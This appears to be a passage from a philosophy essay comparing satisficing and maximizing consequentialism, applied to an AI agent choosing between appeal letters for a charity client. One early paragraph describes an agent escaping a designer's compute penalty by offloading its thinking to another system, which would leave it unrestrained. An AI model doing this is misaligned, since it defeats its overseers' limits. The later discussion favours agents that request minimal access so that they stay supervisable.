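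Designers could instead make an agent milder by lowering its utility as it uses more computation, as *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes. In the search example, if each draft really lowers utility by 0.5, the agent should accept a letter at 90. If its designers set the penalty at 2 per draft, it will accept one at 80. They might do this because they distrust very high scores, but the agent is still maximizing the utility they gave it. It could also avoid the penalty by having another system do its thinking, after which nothing would restrain it. The paper suggests that even a poorly designed penalty might offer some protection, since a mild agent is less likely to find a way around it, but describes it as very uncertain whether this would work in practice.

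### Enough for the person being helped

Even with perfect estimates, an agent might stop because the person it is helping doesn't need any more. Hurka argues that this reason is plausible for some goods but not others. The goods he calls subjective, such as pleasure, consist in how a person feels or whether she gets what she wants. Those he calls objective, such as knowledge and achievement, are worth having whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

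Hurka finds an absolute level attractive for subjective goods. We should help someone who is miserable, but once they are reasonably content, we have no duty to make them ecstatic. He thinks the same rule is wrong for objective goods such as achievement. Someone with the talents of Bach or Einstein could pass any ordinary level of achievement with little effort, and it seems wrong to say that they would then have no duty to develop their gifts further.

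Hurka also points out that "contentment" and "satisfaction" suggest a state that a person either reaches or doesn't, while "excellence" and "perfection" suggest going as far as possible. But not everyone divides the goods this way. Hurka notes that Martha Nussbaum attributes to Aristotle the view that society should bring each citizen up to a threshold of capability for objectively good activities. Hurka thinks this reading ignores many passages in which Aristotle tells people to aim as high as they can.

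Hurka thinks that once a person is happy, morality doesn't demand that we make her happier. Joseph Raz had called happiness "satiable", meaning that its demands can be completely satisfied, but Hurka replies that a happy person can become happier still, for example by feeling a more intense satisfaction with her life. A maximizer could accept Hurka's examples by supposing that extra pleasure has no value above a certain level, so that all the options above it tie for best. But on Hurka's view a better outcome is available and the agent need not choose it, so he is defending a good-enough standard of rightness. Of the reasons considered here, this is the best one for satisficing.

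Hurka's example may not apply to every case, since we may be excusing the bystander partly because she would have to go and get the chocolate bar. If she were already holding two bars and knew which one the other person would enjoy more, handing him the other for no reason would be a little unkind. An AI agent with no burdens is always in this position when it has two finished options.

The political version of the idea is called sufficientarianism. Harry Frankfurt, its best-known defender, argued that it matters morally whether everyone has enough money, not whether everyone has the same amount. Paula Casal later separated two claims that sufficientarians make. The positive claim is that it is especially important for people to have enough. The negative claim is that how benefits are distributed above that threshold doesn't matter.

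The positive claim is hard to deny. But there is an obvious objection to a strong version of the negative claim, on which benefits above the line don't count at all. Suppose we score people's lives from 0 to 100 and 50 is enough. A week of migraines brings a woman down from 80 to 65, and we have a free remedy at hand. On the strong version, we have no reason to give it to her, because she has enough with or without it. Most of us would think relieving her pain still counts for something, even if people below the line should come first.

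A consequentialist can include that priority when she works out the value of an outcome. For example, she could count each point in full up to 50 and at a tenth of its value above 50:

| Change | Gain in points | Value of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one person from 40 to 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Raise another from 60 to 100 | 40 | 4 |

A maximizer who uses these values helps the person below the line, though the other would gain eight times as many points. If nobody is below the line and she has nothing better to do, she must still help the person at 60, because 4 is more than nothing. If she gives no value to points above 50, she may stop, because by her measure helping would not improve the outcome. Either way, her values determine when she may stop, so she doesn't need a separate rule that counts a worse outcome as good enough.

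Sufficientarianism also does not justify the advice agent in sending the weaker appeal letter. If the woman has enough only when she receives the benefit, raising her chance of winning from 60 to 65 percent raises her chance of having enough by the same amount.

The charity might still promise every claimant a minimum standard of help. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that service contracts usually specify the lowest acceptable performance, not the best the provider could achieve. It argues that an agent should have to account for failures or poor performance, and that a result short of the best is not in itself a failure. This is sensible advice about when to open an investigation, but a minimum standard, like the caseworker's pass mark, doesn't permit the agent to reject a letter it knows is stronger.

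### When there is no best option

Maximizers face a harder problem when every option is worse than some other. Suppose a genie offers to give a family as many happy days as the agent names, as long as the number is finite. The agent could always have named a higher number, so under maximizing consequentialism every choice is wrong. Naming a million is wrong, and so is refusing the offer, even though refusing is much worse.

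A satisficer can say that 10,000 days would be enough and that the agent may name that number or any higher one. This is an advantage over the simple maximizing formula, but Gustaf Arrhenius pointed out that a threshold set at an absolute level can fail in a similar way. Suppose the level is 100 and the genie will grant any amount below 100 but not 100 itself. The agent can choose 99, 99.9 or 99.99, but no choice reaches the level and there is always a better one, so the clause that permits the best available option when none is good enough doesn't help.

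| Standard | The genie grants any finite amount | The genie grants any amount below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | Nothing is right | Nothing is right |
| Absolute level of 100, or the best if none reaches it | 100 or more is right | Nothing is right |
| At least 90 percent of the upper limit | No limit to measure from | 90 or more is right |

The percentage standard works in cases like Arrhenius's if we measure against the limit that the options approach, but when the amounts are unlimited there is no limit to measure against. A satisficer could avoid both failures by accepting any act that meets either standard. Lowering the absolute level would also solve Arrhenius's case, but the genie could then set its limit at the new level.

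A maximizer can also change her theory to deal with the genie. She could say that an act is right if no available act is better and that when there is no best act, and only then, any sufficiently good act is right. This adds a threshold to her theory, so she concedes something to the satisficer. But it is still wrong on this view for Achilles to leave people in poverty, because he could have typed the number on the screen. It is also wrong for the advice agent to send the weaker of two letters, because the other letter is the best option.

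Scalar consequentialists avoid the conclusion that every option is wrong, since they only rank the options. But if the ranking has no top, the agent can't use it to settle which number to name. The agent still has to pick one, and nobody can fault it for not picking the best number, because no number is best.

A real agent is less likely to face this problem because its compute is limited. With 20,000 tokens, it can write only finitely many numbers, so one of them is the largest. If it may use only digits, it should fill the available space with nines.

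A related problem arises when an agent can always improve its work. Suppose the woman's letter gives her a 60 percent chance of winning, and each further night's work would halve her chance of losing, from 40 percent to 20, then to 10, then to 5. If the agent could wait forever without harming her, there would be no best night to send the letter, and if it always waited one more night, it would never send it. But the tribunal has a deadline and the woman needs money in the meantime. Once the agent takes into account how each night's delay harms her, there is a best night to stop.

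### Moderation as a by-product

Slote thought a moderate person could take less simply because she didn't need more. In his half of *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), Pettit argued that a consequentialist who judges policies of choice as well as single options may have good, though inconclusive, reasons to prefer a satisficing policy. One reason is that moderation may itself be worth having. Pettit thought that moderation, like computational ease, is a by-product. A woman who checks before each choice whether moderation will make her happier than grasping for the extra money is still counting her gains, so she isn't moderate. To become moderate, she has to stop calculating and be content with enough.

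The value of being moderate can therefore justify a policy of accepting less, even if some of the resulting choices are not the best available. But a maximizer who compares whole policies can adopt this policy for the same reason. If moderate people live better or treat others better, she should try to become moderate. If moderation brings no such benefit, Pettit's thesis B still rules the policy out.

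A satisficer could appeal instead to a reason unrelated to producing value, but van Roojen argued that she would then have abandoned consequentialism. Claiming that moderation has special value from the agent's own point of view wouldn't help her, because an agent who took less would then be getting more of that value.

The advice agent probably could not benefit from moderation as a person does. Moderation spares a person envy and restlessness and gives her time to enjoy what she has. If the agent has no welfare, it gains none of this. Its moderation could still benefit other people. Without it, the agent might ask for the woman's full medical history when two recent reports would do, or request permanent access to her email, just to write a slightly better appeal. An agent that prefers to work with only what it needs is easier to supervise and puts less private information at risk.

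The charity could have the agent weigh privacy and oversight in each case, but an agent that is good at finding reasons for more access may find them too often. A settled disposition to ask for little might work better. A person who wants to become moderate has to work out whether the trait is valuable and also instill it in herself. The agent's designers can avoid the difficulty that Pettit describes, because they can work out the trait's value themselves and then train it into a system that doesn't repeat the calculation.

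This gives the designers a reason to limit what the agent asks for, but no similar reason to limit how much it helps. Choosing the stronger of two finished letters requires no more access and exposes no more of the woman's records, unless the stronger letter discloses something she would rather keep private. In that case the agent should ask her, and if she objects, the letter more likely to win may not be the better one for her.

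Training may be too crude to separate these habits. Suppose the only method that stops the agent from demanding unnecessary records also makes it send the weaker letter once in a thousand cases. The designers might reasonably accept this if protecting privacy matters more than the lost appeals. They would still have reason to correct the habit as soon as they could do so without losing the privacy protection. A caseworker who noticed the stronger letter in time should send it.
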